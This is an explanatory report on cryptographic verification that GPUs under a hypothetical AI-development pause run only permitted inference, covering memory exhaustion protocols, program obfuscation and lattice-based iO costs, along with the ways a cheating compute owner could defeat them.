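# Verifying neural-network computation without program obfuscation: what the general scheme costs and what restricting to matrix multiplications and ReLUs saves

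## What is to be verified, and the cryptographic tools involved

Compute verification means checking what a computer has been doing when its owner may have reasons to misreport it. Most of the interest in it comes from arms control. If governments agreed to pause or limit AI development, each would want evidence that the others were not secretly training new models on their GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic for modern AI. Such an agreement is still only a proposal, but *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys ways to verify one.

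A research note posted in December 2025 asks whether a compute owner can prove, with cryptography, that a GPU does little besides an allowed computation. The setting is a hypothetical pause during which owners could keep their GPUs running for inference, which means using an already trained model to answer requests, as long as the model was on an agreed list. Turning every GPU off would be easier to check, but people would lose services they value. If the GPUs stay on, an owner can answer requests with the permitted model and also use them to train a stronger one.

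The note assumes that large amounts of inference on the permitted model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, would do no harm. Its author concedes that this could be false, for instance if the owner used the model's answers to train a better one, and also doubts that software is the right tool when two governments could simply set up the machines together. The note's general solution relies on program obfuscation, which hides how a program works while leaving it able to run, but this takes far too much computation to use here. The author suggests restricting the solution to matrix multiplications and ReLUs, the two operations that make up a simple neural network, but leaves open whether that would help.

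### Correctness and exclusivity

The prover owns the machine and runs the computation, and the verifier checks what the prover ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the same terms, borrowed from computer security. In a treaty, the prover might be a cloud company and the verifier an inspectorate that the other side trusts.

A verifier could want two different guarantees. One is correctness, which means that a given output came from the agreed program and input. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes the ordinary case where this guarantee is missing. A client sends a prompt to a hosted language model and gets back text, but cannot tell from the text alone whether the server ran the advertised model, rounded its weights more coarsely than promised, or cut the answer short.

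The guarantee sought in the note is exclusivity, meaning that the machine did little besides the agreed computation. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, staged violations of it on a real GPU by switching back and forth between declared inference and prohibited training. A coil around the supply cable recorded the current, and a monitor fitted only to recordings of permitted work detected all 188 violations, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson used a physical measurement, whereas the note concerns detecting the same kind of violation in software.

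The central difficulty is that the declared inference in Kimpson's scenario can be correct. A claim of correctness has the form "program C on input x gives y", and its truth depends only on C, x and y. Suppose honest inference keeps a GPU busy for 60% of the day. The owner can attach a valid proof to every answer and still use the other 40% for training. More proofs would not help, since each would only cover another answer. Conversely, a GPU with no room for other work can still return wrong answers.

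Baker and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between checking that declarations of AI chip use are accurate and checking that there is no undeclared use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) likewise separates catching prohibited workloads as they run from auditing declared training runs for false declarations. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, undeclared use can also happen in a data centre unknown to the verifier. Exclusivity does not cover that case, because a protocol that runs on a known GPU does not help find a hidden one.

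They also point out that a verification regime is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part, because a sensible cheat will choose the violation least likely to be detected. Excellent proofs of correctness are therefore of little use to a treaty verifier who has no check on exclusivity.

"Little besides" still needs a definition. The note tries one that starts with a class of harmless computations, such as those that fit in 1% of the machine's memory. A prover who computes anything outside that class, other than the agreed computation, must be reported with probability at least 99%. The note describes this definition as too strict, because an honest prover running Llama also learns the values in the middle of the network, and strictly speaking those are the answer to a different problem. It offers no better definition.

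### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by repeatedly multiplying the list by a matrix of learned numbers, called weights, and applying a simple non-linear function to the result.

For example, a layer of two neurons might receive the input (3, 1). The first neuron has weights 2 and −1, so it computes 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. The second has weights 1 and −4, so it computes 1·3 − 4·1 = −1. ReLU, the function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, keeps the 5 and turns the −1 into 0. If an output neuron weights these two results by 1 and 2, the network's output is 1·5 + 2·0 = 5.

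Without the ReLU, the answer would have been 5 − 2 = 3, which a single neuron with weights 4 and −9 computes directly from the input. In general, matrices with nothing non-linear between them can be multiplied into one matrix, so the extra layers add nothing. The network therefore needs the ReLUs, even though they take very little arithmetic.

Matrix products account for most of the computation in a language model. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a laptop or phone send them to a powerful, untrusted server and do the non-linear steps itself, since those take much less computation.

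Llama, the model the note has in mind, does more than multiply by fixed matrices and apply ReLUs, though, so a scheme limited to those operations would not run it as Meta released it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, lists the activation function as SwiGLU, which passes one list of numbers through a smooth curve resembling ReLU and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by a second list. The model also rescales its values at every layer, and its attention step, which lets each word draw on earlier ones, multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

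### The cryptographic tools

Program obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works while still letting it run. For example, suppose a program prints "open" when someone types 7391. Anyone who reads the source learns the number. An obfuscated copy would still print "open" for 7391, but reading it would not reveal the number.

An attacker could try all ten thousand codes, so the ideal form, virtual black-box obfuscation, requires only that the obfuscated program reveal no more than its inputs and outputs do. Cryptographers have proved that no method achieves even this for programs in general. Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, is a weaker form that the proof does not rule out. For example, one program might compute x(x + 1) and another x² + x, with the shorter padded so that both are the same size. If someone obfuscates one of the two, no realistic attacker can tell which one it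 was.

iO does not directly guarantee that a secret stays hidden, but it can be used to hide one. Suppose two programs behave identically but contain different secret keys. The obfuscated form of the first does not reveal its key, because an attacker cannot tell which of the two programs was obfuscated.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it. A toy version works modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Adding a secret key, say 58, encrypts 3 as 61, and adding another key, 71, encrypts 4 as 75. Given only 61 and 75, a server can add them to get 36. The key holder adds the keys to get 29, then subtracts this from 36 to get 7. The toy version supports only addition. Fully homomorphic encryption also supports multiplication, which is enough to run any program. The server's result is still encrypted, whereas an obfuscated program gives its result unencrypted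 to whoever runs it.

A mask is random-looking data added to a value, or multiplied into it, to hide the value from the prover. Suppose the verifier wants the prover to apply the two-neuron layer above to (3, 1) without seeing the input. The verifier adds the mask (10, 1) and sends (13, 2), and the prover's matrix product is (24, 5). Subtracting the matrix product for the mask, (19, 6), leaves (5, −1), the correct product for (3, 1). Merbaum and colleagues hide a client's prompt this way, working modulo a prime of about 31 bits so that the masked numbers look random over the whole range. The method fails for ReLU. Because all the entries of (24, 5) and (19, 6) are positive, ReLU leaves both unchanged, and subtracting still gives (5, −1) instead of the correct output, (5, 0).

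A succinct proof is a short proof that a long computation was done correctly, and it takes little computation to check. Solberg's system produces one for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), one GPU takes 92.5 seconds to make the proof, which is 134.8 MiB, and the verifier takes 19 seconds to check it on a single processor core. The proof is short only in comparison with the weights, which would take up about 32 GB at one byte each and which the verifier does not need.

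Overhead is the amount of a resource, such as time, that the verifiable computation uses divided by the amount the plain one uses. An overhead figure is hard to interpret without knowing which party and which resource it refers to. Solberg's prover has a time overhead of 41 to 50 relative to computing the same tokens without a proof. In Merbaum and colleagues' protocol, the server does an ordinary multiplication and almost no extra work, so its overhead is about 1. The client spends 7.27 milliseconds on a product with a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix that would take it 135.12 milliseconds to compute alone, so the overhead in client time is about 0.05. Both systems check correctness but not exclusivity.

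### The reference workload

The reference workload for this report's estimates is the note's own example, Llama 3.3 70B generating text on GPUs comparable to NVIDIA's H100. The model's licence, on Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024), gives a release date of 6 December 2024. The copy of the model card in PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct* lists Llama 3.1 70B as the base model, so the published dimensions of the Llama 3 family apply. The model has 80 layers. Between layers, each token is represented by a list of 8,192 numbers, and the length of this list is called the width. Inside each layer, a feed-forward block expands the list to 28,672 numbers and then reduces it to 8,192 again.

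Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, count the weights in each part of LLaMA 3 70B. Each feed-forward block has three matrices of 8,192 by 28,672, which makes about 56 billion weights over 80 layers. Attention adds 12 billion, and the tables that convert between tokens and numbers add 2 billion. The total of about 70 billion agrees with the 7.06 × 10¹⁰ parameters listed in NVIDIA's *llama 3.3 70b instruct* (2024).

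Generating a token uses nearly every weight once, in one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. That is a third of the 4.2 × 10¹¹ that Austin and colleagues give for training on a token, which also requires a backward pass through the network. The generation count leaves out attention's comparisons with earlier tokens, which add about 8% when the context is 4,096 tokens long.

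There are far fewer non-linear steps than operations in the matrix products. The feed-forward blocks apply their smooth curve 28,672 × 80 times per token, or about 2.3 million times, which is roughly once for every 60,000 matrix-product operations. Attention needs about 21 million exponentials for each new token at a context of 4,096 tokens. If a cryptographic method made each non-linear step take a thousand times as much work as a multiplication, the feed-forward curves would still add only a few per cent to the total. If each step took a million times as much work, the curves would require far more work than the matrix products.

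The note rounds an H100's specifications to 100 GB of memory, about 3,000 GB/s between that memory and the arithmetic units, 10 GB/s to disk and 0.1 GB/s to the auditor. NVIDIA lists one version with 80 GB and 3,350 GB/s and another with 94 GB and 3,900 GB/s, so the rounding is fair, if a little generous on memory. That difference can affect whether a model fits. Llama 3.3 70B fills about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and needs two GPUs. At 8 bits it fills about 70 GB, which leaves some 9 GB on an 80 GB card. Part of that goes to the key-value cache, the data the model stores about each token in the conversation. *How To Scale Your Model*, the online textbook that contains Austin and colleagues' chapter, gives the cache's size as 160 KiB per token at 8 bits, so the leftover space would hold roughly 57,000 tokens.

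To serve a single user, the GPU must read all 70 GB of weights for every token, which takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take well under one. An honest server can therefore leave most of its arithmetic units idle, though only work that rarely accesses memory could use them while the weights are being read. Serving many users at once uses each read of the weights for many tokens, which closes much of the gap between reading time and arithmetic time. The link to the auditor is a far tighter constraint, since sending 100 GB over it takes 1,000 seconds, while a GPU can read all 100 GB of its memory in about a thirtieth of a second.

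The note also requires that a good protocol never report an honest prover and that it at most double that prover's time and memory compared with the plain computation, apart from a fixed start-up overhead. A 17-minute transfer at the start would count as start-up overhead. After that, the single-user token that took 21 milliseconds may take up to 42, during which the link to the auditor can carry about 4 MB. Doubling the memory would move the 8-bit model from one GPU to two. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times the plain running time, which is more than twenty times what the limit allows.

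## The obfuscation-based scheme, step by step

The note's scheme for a busy GPU builds on a simpler check for an idle one. In both, the verifier fills the prover's memory with data that the prover must keep, which leaves little room for other work. The author calls this kind of check a memory exhaustion protocol.

### What the protocol has to guarantee

In a memory exhaustion protocol, the prover and verifier exchange messages over a fixed interval, and the verifier then decides whether to report the prover for breaking the treaty. In the note's terms, a protocol is L-secure if it meets the 99% standard for exclusivity described earlier, where L is the class of harmless computations. It is L-great if it also meets the note's requirements on honest provers and overhead.

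The author uses a class written Y_ε for L, where ε is a small fraction such as 0.01. On a machine with N bits of memory, a computation in Y_ε has a read-only input of N bits and can use εN bits of memory freely. It may also borrow the remaining (1 − ε)N bits if it restores their original contents. Complexity theorists call the borrowed part catalytic space because, like a chemical catalyst, it is unchanged at the end.

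Borrowed memory can do some work even though it is full. Suppose two occupied cells hold 5 and 7, and a program needs the product of x = 2 and y = 3. It adds x to the first cell and y to the second at different moments, and keeps a running total in one free cell:

(5 + 2)(7 + 3) − (5 + 2)·7 − 5·(7 + 3) + 5·7 = 70 − 49 − 50 + 35 = 6.

At the end it subtracts x and y, so the cells hold 5 and 7 again. The total would have been 6 whatever the cells held at first. This method is needlessly complicated for multiplying 2 by 3, but it also works when x and y are the results of longer calculations that the program can add to an occupied cell but has no free space to store. The author suggests ignoring such tricks and thinking of Y_ε as whatever fits in εN bits, because the catalytic part is "probably not particularly useful", but gives no argument for this.

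Y_ε limits memory but not time. A prover with 1 GB free can keep every arithmetic unit busy all day and still be inside Y_0.01. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages, so 1 GB has room for some 60 million weights, less than a thousandth of Llama's 70 billion. That may be acceptable for a treaty about frontier models. The author still suspects that Y_ε is the wrong class and that a better one would take time into account.

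### Checking an idle machine

The simplest protocol assumes a machine with one memory and no disk. At the start of the interval, the verifier sends enough random bits to fill 99% of the memory. At the end, it asks for the bits back and compares them with the ones it sent.

Random bits are good filler because the prover cannot compress them. If the prover frees k bits by storing the filler in a shorter form, that form has only one possible value for every 2^k possible fillers, so the prover can return the right filler with probability at most 1 in 2^k. Freeing even 20 bits works at most about once in a million attempts. The prover may scramble the filler for a while and unscramble it later, so the definition must allow for catalytic space. A catalytic program must restore any contents, whereas a cheating prover only has to restore random ones. The author relies on a collaborator's opinion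 that this difference does not matter, given plausible assumptions about circuit complexity.

Sending 99 GB over the note's 0.1 GB/s link takes 16.5 minutes, and returning it takes another 16.5. Those 33 minutes are about 2% of a day-long interval but more than half of an hour-long one. Short intervals therefore give a weak guarantee, because the prover's memory is partly free during both transfers: the filler arrives gradually, and the prover can discard whatever it has already sent back.

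A prover with a disk can defeat this protocol. At 10 GB/s, the prover can copy the filler to disk in ten seconds, use the whole GPU until just before the end, and then copy the filler back.

The note's second protocol uses deadlines and sends less data. The verifier sends a 100-bit seed x₀, and the prover expands it into 99 GB of filler with a deliberately slow hash function, H_slow. The function has to be slow because a prover with the seed could otherwise delete the filler and regenerate it on demand. The verifier then keeps sending fresh 100-bit challenges. The prover stretches each challenge x_t to the length of the filler with SHA-256, a standard fast hash function, and returns the dot product of the two strings modulo 2. This is a single bit, which is 1 if both strings have a 1 in an odd number of positions.

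For example, if the filler is 10110010 and the stretched challenge is 11010110, both have a 1 in the first, fourth and seventh positions. Three is odd, so the answer is 1. A prover who has lost the filler's fourth bit can only guess. Each guess has a half chance of being right, so seven in a row are all right less than 1% of the time. The verifier reports any answer that is wrong or takes more than twice as long as an honest prover needs. The author sets the slow hash so that recomputing a missing 1% of the filler would take ten times as long as an honest answer.

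The timings in the note are placeholders. The author assumes that an honest answer takes as long as sending a 100-bit challenge, but admits there is no reason it should. Sending 100 bits at 0.1 GB/s takes 125 nanoseconds. Just reading 99 GB of filler from GPU memory takes 33 milliseconds, about 260,000 times as long, so H_slow would have to be proportionally slower.

On a real machine, the prover could also keep part of the filler on disk and fetch it when a challenge arrives, or have the CPU do part of the dot product from its own memory. The author expects the disk to be too slow to help, but calls the CPU question "fairly dicey" and hasn't worked it out.

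On the note's own hardware figures, both attacks seem to succeed. Stretching one challenge to 99 GB takes 3.1 billion evaluations of SHA-256, at roughly 2,000 simple operations each. At 10¹² operations per second, the note's figure for the GPU's ordinary cores, this takes about six seconds. The disk can deliver 60 GB in that time, so the prover needs to keep only about 40 GB of filler in GPU memory. The GPU's matrix units are also available, since SHA-256 does not use them. If the GPU were ten times faster than the note assumes, the disk could still deliver 6 GB, six times the permitted 1%. The CPU, at about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, could do 3% of the work, replacing 3 GB of filler.

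The same figures support the author's suggestion to replace the dot product with a matrix product. The GPU does about 10¹⁴ operations per second on matrix products, about 3,000 times as many as the CPU, so the CPU could cover only about 0.03% of the filler. The challenge would also have to be quick to generate. If reading the memory were the slowest part, an answer would take 33 milliseconds, and the disk delivers a third of a gigabyte in that time.

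Cryptographers have studied the property that the timed protocol needs. In *Verifiable Capacity-bound Functions*, Ateniese, Chen and colleagues define functions that nobody can evaluate without reading a minimum number of bits from memory. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores whether timing and memory measurements can show how heavily a GPU is being used when neither the GPU nor its host computer is trustworthy.

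### Running a computation on encrypted memory

These protocols work only for an idle machine, because a GPU whose memory is full of filler cannot run Llama. One solution is to use filler that holds something useful. *Proofs of Catalytic Space* (Pietrzak, 2018) does this for storage by letting the prover show that it has set space aside while keeping its own data there. The note's scheme goes further and uses the encrypted working memory of the agreed computation as the filler.

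It treats the computation as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that changes its memory a small piece at a time, always by the same rule. Call the rule U. The scheme then has four steps:

1. The verifier chooses a secret permutation π, which turns each small block of memory into another block of the same size. Without the key, π looks like a random shuffle of all possible blocks.
2. The verifier fills 99% of the prover's memory with encrypted zeros, by applying π to each block of a blank memory and sending the result.
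3. The verifier also sends an obfuscated program that maps x to π(U(π⁻¹(x))). It decrypts a piece of memory, carries out one step of the computation and encrypts the result. The prover runs it over and over.
4. At the end the prover sends back its memory, and the verifier checks that the computation was right, possibly with the help of a succinct proof.

In a toy version, each block holds one decimal digit and the rule U adds 1. Suppose π sends 0 to 7, 1 to 3, 2 to 9 and 3 to 0. The prover receives a blank memory of four blocks as 7777. It gives the program a 7, which the program internally decrypts to 0. The program then adds 1 and returns the encrypted result, 3. Given the 3, it returns 9, and given the 9, it returns 0. The prover has counted from 0 to 3 but has seen only the encrypted digits 7, 3, 9 and 0.

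The encryption is meant to stop the prover from using the memory for anything else. If the prover could read the memory, it would find long runs of zeros and other regular data, compress them, and use the freed space. Encrypted blocks should look random and so resist compression, like the filler in the idle check. A permutation is convenient because its output is no larger than its input, whereas most encryption makes data longer and would use up the memory allowance. The obfuscation hides the key of π from the prover, even though the program uses it at every step. The final check provides correctness and also gives the prover a reason to keep the encrypted memory until the end. The scheme even meets the strict definition of exclusivity, which the author considered excessive, under which the prover may not learn the network's intermediate values.

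The sketch doesn't cover how data gets in and out. The memory starts blank, so the verifier would have to encrypt Llama's weights and send them too, which takes about 12 minutes for 70 GB. To serve users, the obfuscated program would also have to accept new prompts and release the answers unencrypted.

The author conjectures that the scheme is "basically" Y_0.01-great for a machine with no disk and no deadlines, and thinks the tricks from the timed protocol would probably extend it to a real GPU. Elsewhere the author calls this analysis very non-rigorous and "plausibly false", and worries that the prover could "mess with" the computation unless the verifier adds some salting (extra random data mixed into the encryption).

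### Attacks that perfect obfuscation would not stop

That worry is justified. An attacker can carry out several attacks just by choosing the obfuscated program's inputs, without examining its internals, so these attacks work however good the obfuscation is.

The toy version shows the simplest way to save memory. The blank memory arrived as 7777, which can be stored as "four sevens". At full size, with blocks of 16 bytes, the starting memory is one block repeated 6.2 billion times, so the prover can keep a single copy and a list of the blocks that have changed since. Early in the computation, this frees nearly all the memory. Making the encryption depend on a block's address fixes the problem, because zeros at different addresses then look different. Disk encryption does this routinely, and it need not make the blocks larger.

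The prover can also save old blocks and reuse them. The program has no memory of its own, so it cannot check whether a block is current. It also cannot detect meaningless input. π permutes all possible blocks, so any string of the right length decrypts to something the program will process.

The danger is that the prover can recreate encrypted memory blocks on demand and so does not have to store them. Learning their contents would tell it little, since Llama's weights are public. Suppose that at some point the agreed computation fills 20 GB with intermediate results that do not depend on what that memory held before. Just before this begins, the prover saves the machine's encrypted state, which is tiny. It lets the computation fill the 20 GB, then deletes the results and trains another model in the space. Shortly before the final check, it returns to the saved state and repeats the pass,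 giving the program junk wherever it expects an old block. This produces the same 20 GB of encrypted results, so the verifier sees nothing wrong. Making the encryption depend on the address does not help, because the replay visits the same addresses.

How much memory this frees depends on the computation. Llama's weights never change while it runs, so a replay can't recreate them, and the prover has to keep all 70 GB or copy them to disk, if it has one. A replay can recreate the key-value cache and the values passed between layers, because the program writes them. On the note's machine, these and any leftover filler could take up to 29 GB.

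### How cryptographers secure the tape

Cryptographers had faced the same problem a decade earlier, while trying to obfuscate whole Turing machines. Koppula, Lewko and Waters (2015), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation for Turing Machines with Unbounded Memory*, start with an obfuscated program that carries out one step on encrypted memory, which is very close to the note's idea. Their program also signs all its output and rejects input without a valid signature. They remark that this design is fairly easy to prove secure with virtual black-box obfuscation.

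In their full construction, the program receives an encrypted symbol from the tape (the machine's memory) and the machine's encrypted state. It also receives a time step t, the time at which the symbol was written, and a short fingerprint of the whole tape. Before it decrypts anything, it makes two checks:

- A proof must show that this symbol, with this writing time, is what the fingerprinted tape holds at the position due for reading at time t. The writing time must be earlier than t.
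- The state and the fingerprint must carry a signature made with the key for step t − 1.

The program decrypts its inputs only if both checks pass. It then computes the next step, encrypts the results with a key for time t, updates the fingerprint, and signs the new state and fingerprint together. An old symbol fails the first check because the fingerprint has changed since then. A state from one moment combined with a fingerprint from another fails the second check because no signature covers that pair.

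The fingerprint works like the top of a hash tree, which is built by hashing blocks of memory in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one short value remains. To prove what a block contains, the prover supplies the hashes beside the path from that block to the top. With 16-byte blocks and 32-byte hashes, an ordinary hash tree for 99 GB would take another 198 GB, exceeding the note's memory limit. Blocks of 4 KB would reduce this to about 0.8 GB, but the obfuscated program would then have to handle 4 KB at every step. The next section discusses that overhead.

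Jain and Jin (2022), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*, had to defend against similar attacks, which they call "mix-and-match" attacks, when they obfuscated a circuit one gate at a time. Most of the difficulty was ensuring that the separately obfuscated pieces would work only in the intended combination.

The scheme needs to keep the prover's memory full, which these checks alone don't do because Koppula and colleagues designed them for secrecy. Their tape starts with only the input written on it, and blank cells take no storage, so a prover can delete the tape and rerun the whole computation from the short input. The encryption draws its randomness from the time step, so the rerun would produce exactly the same tape, which does not harm secrecy.

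The two ideas seem to work better together. Suppose the memory starts full of incompressible filler, encrypted by address as above, and the program requires proof of a block's current contents before overwriting it. A prover that has deleted some filler then cannot rerun the steps that overwrote it, because it cannot supply the old blocks. It has to keep either the old block or the new one, and they are the same size. This blocks the 20 GB replay, although it is a sketch of a repair and nobody has proved it secure. Preventing a prover from moving the whole encrypted memory to disk would still require deadlines.

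An earlier construction, from *Indistinguishability Obfuscation of Iterated Circuits and RAM Programs* (Canetti, Holmgren and colleagues, 2014), also resembles the note's scheme. It obfuscates programs that can jump to any memory address. According to Koppula and colleagues, its set-up takes time proportional to the most memory the program will ever use, which they count as a drawback to be removed. In a memory exhaustion protocol this would be an advantage, since the verifier wants to send the prover a full-sized encoded memory anyway.

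### Whether any obfuscator could hide the key

Even a repaired scheme needs an obfuscator. The author would like to assume the ideal kind, virtual black-box obfuscation, but notes that it is impossible. Barak and colleagues proved this in 2001 by constructing a program that reveals a secret when run on its own code. The program uses three long random strings, α, β and γ. On input α, it outputs β. If its input is a program that outputs β when given α, it outputs γ. On any other input, it outputs nothing.

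Someone who can only submit inputs will practically never guess α or write a program that turns α into β, so they will practically never see γ. But anyone who has a working copy of the program, however thoroughly obfuscated, can run the copy with its own code as input. That code outputs β when given α, so the run outputs γ, and the code has revealed something that its inputs and outputs would not.

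That program is contrived, and the theorem does not rule out hiding the key inside some particular useful program, but it does mean that the choice of π matters. Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) point out in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* that obfuscating an arbitrary pseudorandom permutation provably gives no useful guarantee, because some permutations are built to leak in this way.

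As a fallback, the author says the weaker iO will "probably" be enough. One of two reasons to doubt this is that iO only lets a proof replace a program with another that behaves identically on every input, which makes checks like the ones above awkward to reason about. A fingerprint is much shorter than the tape, so many tapes share each fingerprint, and false proofs about a block's contents exist even if no one could ever find one. Given such a proof, a program that relies on the fingerprint behaves differently from one with the correct symbol built in, so iO gives no guarantee about the pair.

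Koppula and colleagues solved this with a fingerprint that can be set up in two ways. In the normal set-up, false proofs exist but are hard to find, while the special set-up rules them out entirely for one chosen position on the tape. No realistic attacker can tell which set-up is in use. Their security proof switches to the special set-up for the position read at step i, replaces the program with one that has the right answer built in, switches back and moves on to step i + 1. So iO is enough to obfuscate a Turing machine if every component is designed to support this kind of proof, but the note's sketch has no such components.

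The other reason is the permutation itself. Proofs with iO usually rely on a keyed function that one can "puncture", which means modifying the key so that it computes the function everywhere except at one input, where the output becomes a fresh random value, without anyone being able to detect the change. Permutations do not allow this. In the toy version, a random digit substituted for the encryption of 0 would match the encryption of some other digit nine times out of ten, and the result would no longer be a permutation. Shmueli and Zhandry knew of no earlier result obtained by applying iO to a pseudorandom permutation.

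They avoid this problem by swapping outputs instead of replacing them. Their permutation works like a card shuffle that splits the deck in two, shuffles each half by the same method and merges the halves at random. This structure lets them exchange two neighbouring outputs without detection, and a long series of such exchanges produces many other rearrangements. The guarantee also covers programs that use the permutation and its inverse several times, as the note's step does. It requires iO to be secure against unusually powerful attackers, and they say the underlying shuffle is not particularly efficient. Koppula and colleagues avoid the problem by using ordinary public-key encryption instead of a permutation, but that makes each encrypted symbol longer than the original.

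With either approach, a proof for the note's scheme would still have to show that a prover who passes the final check must have had 99% of its memory full throughout. Cryptographers have instead proved that an attacker cannot tell two obfuscated programs apart, or cannot invert a function. The note lists a rigorous analysis as future work.

More recent research has focused on making obfuscated programs smaller. Jain, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, report that the size of an obfuscated Turing machine now grows with the length of its input but not with its running time. For programs that are mostly public, they also obfuscate only the small secret part. So far, they can do this from established assumptions and without dependence on input length only for pairs of programs whose equivalence has a proof in a particular weak system of arithmetic.

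Leaving Llama's 70 GB of public weights outside the obfuscation, and obfuscating only the part that contains the secret key, would make the obfuscated program smaller. But the weights would then sit in memory unencrypted, and the prover could delete them and download them again later. The scheme would lose its guarantee about memory, which was the reason for using obfuscation at all.

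## What general-purpose obfuscation costs

Even if someone repaired the note's scheme and proved it secure, the prover would still have to run the obfuscated step once for every operation of the agreed computation. The verifier obfuscates the step only once, at the start, so a slow obfuscator might be tolerable. The obfuscated step's running time matters far more, because Llama needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The step also takes up memory on the prover's machine, so its size matters too.

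### The 2013 candidate

The 2001 impossibility proof left open whether iO exists, and Garg and colleagues published the first candidate only in 2013. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation of Circuits and its Application in Security* (Li and Di, 2022) describes the candidate in two stages. The first obfuscates only shallow circuits, in which no path from input to output passes through many logic gates. The second extends the method to all circuits.

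In the first stage, the obfuscator turns the circuit into a long list of pairs of small matrices. Each pair is assigned to one input bit. From each pair, the prover takes the first matrix if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1, then multiplies the chosen matrices in order. The product is the identity matrix if the circuit's output is 0 and some other matrix if the output is 1.

For example, suppose the products for the two inputs of an AND gate are A and B, each of which is the identity when its wire carries 0. The gate's product is A·B·A⁻¹·B⁻¹. If A is the identity, this reduces to B·B⁻¹, which is the identity, and the same happens if B is. With suitably chosen matrices, the product is not the identity when both wires carry 1. But the gate's list has to include the matrices for A, B, A⁻¹ and B⁻¹, so it is four times as long as the list for one input. A circuit ten gates deep can need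 4¹⁰ matrices, or about a million.

Anyone could read the program from a list of plain matrices, so the obfuscator multiplies neighbouring matrices by random ones that cancel in the product, then encrypts every entry with a multilinear map. The map lets anyone multiply hidden values a fixed number of times and test whether the result is zero, but is meant to allow nothing else. Encrypted entries get longer as the permitted number of multiplications rises, so a deeper circuit has larger entries as well as many more of them.

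The second stage avoids obfuscating deep circuits. The prover runs the program under fully homomorphic encryption, and the obfuscated part only checks that the prover did this correctly, then decrypts the result.

Researchers tried the candidate on toy functions between 2014 and 2017. Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015), in *Idea*, measured how the circuit's parameters affected the obfuscated program's speed and size. They found the algorithm far from practical, though their implementation could be improved considerably.

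These experiments are mainly of historical interest because the method's security did not hold up well. According to Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective*, the 2013 candidate and its successors relied on new assumptions, many of which other cryptographers later broke.

### Building iO from established assumptions

In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) replaced multilinear maps with bilinear maps, which cryptographers understand much better. A bilinear map allows only one multiplication of hidden values, which is far too few to run a program, so the construction has to do nearly all the computation outside the map.

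The construction uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a longer random-looking string. Part of the seed is public, and calculations on that part can be fairly complicated. The secret part enters only through products of two values, which a bilinear map can handle. To hide the secret part, the construction relies on learning parity with noise (LPN), the assumption that random linear equations with a few corrupted answers look random. A small correction, also simple enough for the bilinear map, repairs the errors these corrupted answers cause.

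This gives functional encryption, in which someone with a key for a function f can compute f(x) from an encryption of x but learn nothing else about x. To turn it into iO, the verifier could give the prover a key for the program. The prover would also need an encryption of each input it wants to use, but it must not have the secret that would let it make other keys.

Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, outlines the usual solution, which builds the input one bit at a time. The prover starts with an encryption of the empty string. A key opens this to encryptions of 0 and 1, and the prover chooses one. If the prover chooses 1, the next key opens that encryption to encryptions of 10 and 11. After L such rounds, the prover has an encryption of its L-bit input and can open it with the key for the program.

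Every round therefore runs the encryption algorithm inside the decryption algorithm. Evaluating a function through decryption takes far longer than running it directly, and here the function is itself complex cryptography. In *Obfuscation*, the first of his two long explanations of the subject, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes this conservative line of constructions and estimates that their running times exceed the lifetime of the universe.

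Formulas in theoretical papers can make the overhead look much smaller. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) lists several bounds on the size of an obfuscated program, including 2|C| + poly(λ, d, n), where |C| is the size of the original circuit, λ is the security level, d is the circuit's depth and n is the length of its input. The first term only doubles the program's size, which would fit the note's limit on memory, and the paper says the overhead should be tolerable for its purpose. But the second term can be enormous, and because the bound limits only size, a program that satisfies it could still take longer than the age of the universe to run.

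### Diamond iO and other lattice constructions

The most active attempt to make iO practical comes from Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation. Their scheme, Diamond iO, replaces the bilinear maps with lattice cryptography. Most lattice cryptography relies on learning with errors (LWE), the assumption that linear equations look random if every answer is slightly wrong. LPN changes only a few answers, but it can change them completely.

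Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, explains the encoding that Diamond iO uses for a bit m on a wire of a circuit:

s(B − mG) + e

Here s is secret, B is a public matrix belonging to the wire, G is a fixed public matrix and e is a small error. To see how multiplication works, treat everything as an ordinary number and set G to 1. Encodings of a and b are then s(B₁ − a) + e₁ and s(B₂ − b) + e₂. If the prover multiplies the first by B₂ and the second by a, and adds the results, the terms containing aB₂ cancel:

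s(B₁B₂ − ab) + (B₂e₁ + ae₂)

This is an encoding of ab, with B₁B₂ as the new public number. The calculation shows two sources of overhead. One is the error, which has grown by a factor of B₂ and would soon make the message unrecoverable. The real scheme uses G to break B₂ into small pieces, which slows the growth, but the error still compounds with every layer of gates. A deep circuit therefore needs larger numbers and matrices from the start to leave room for the error.

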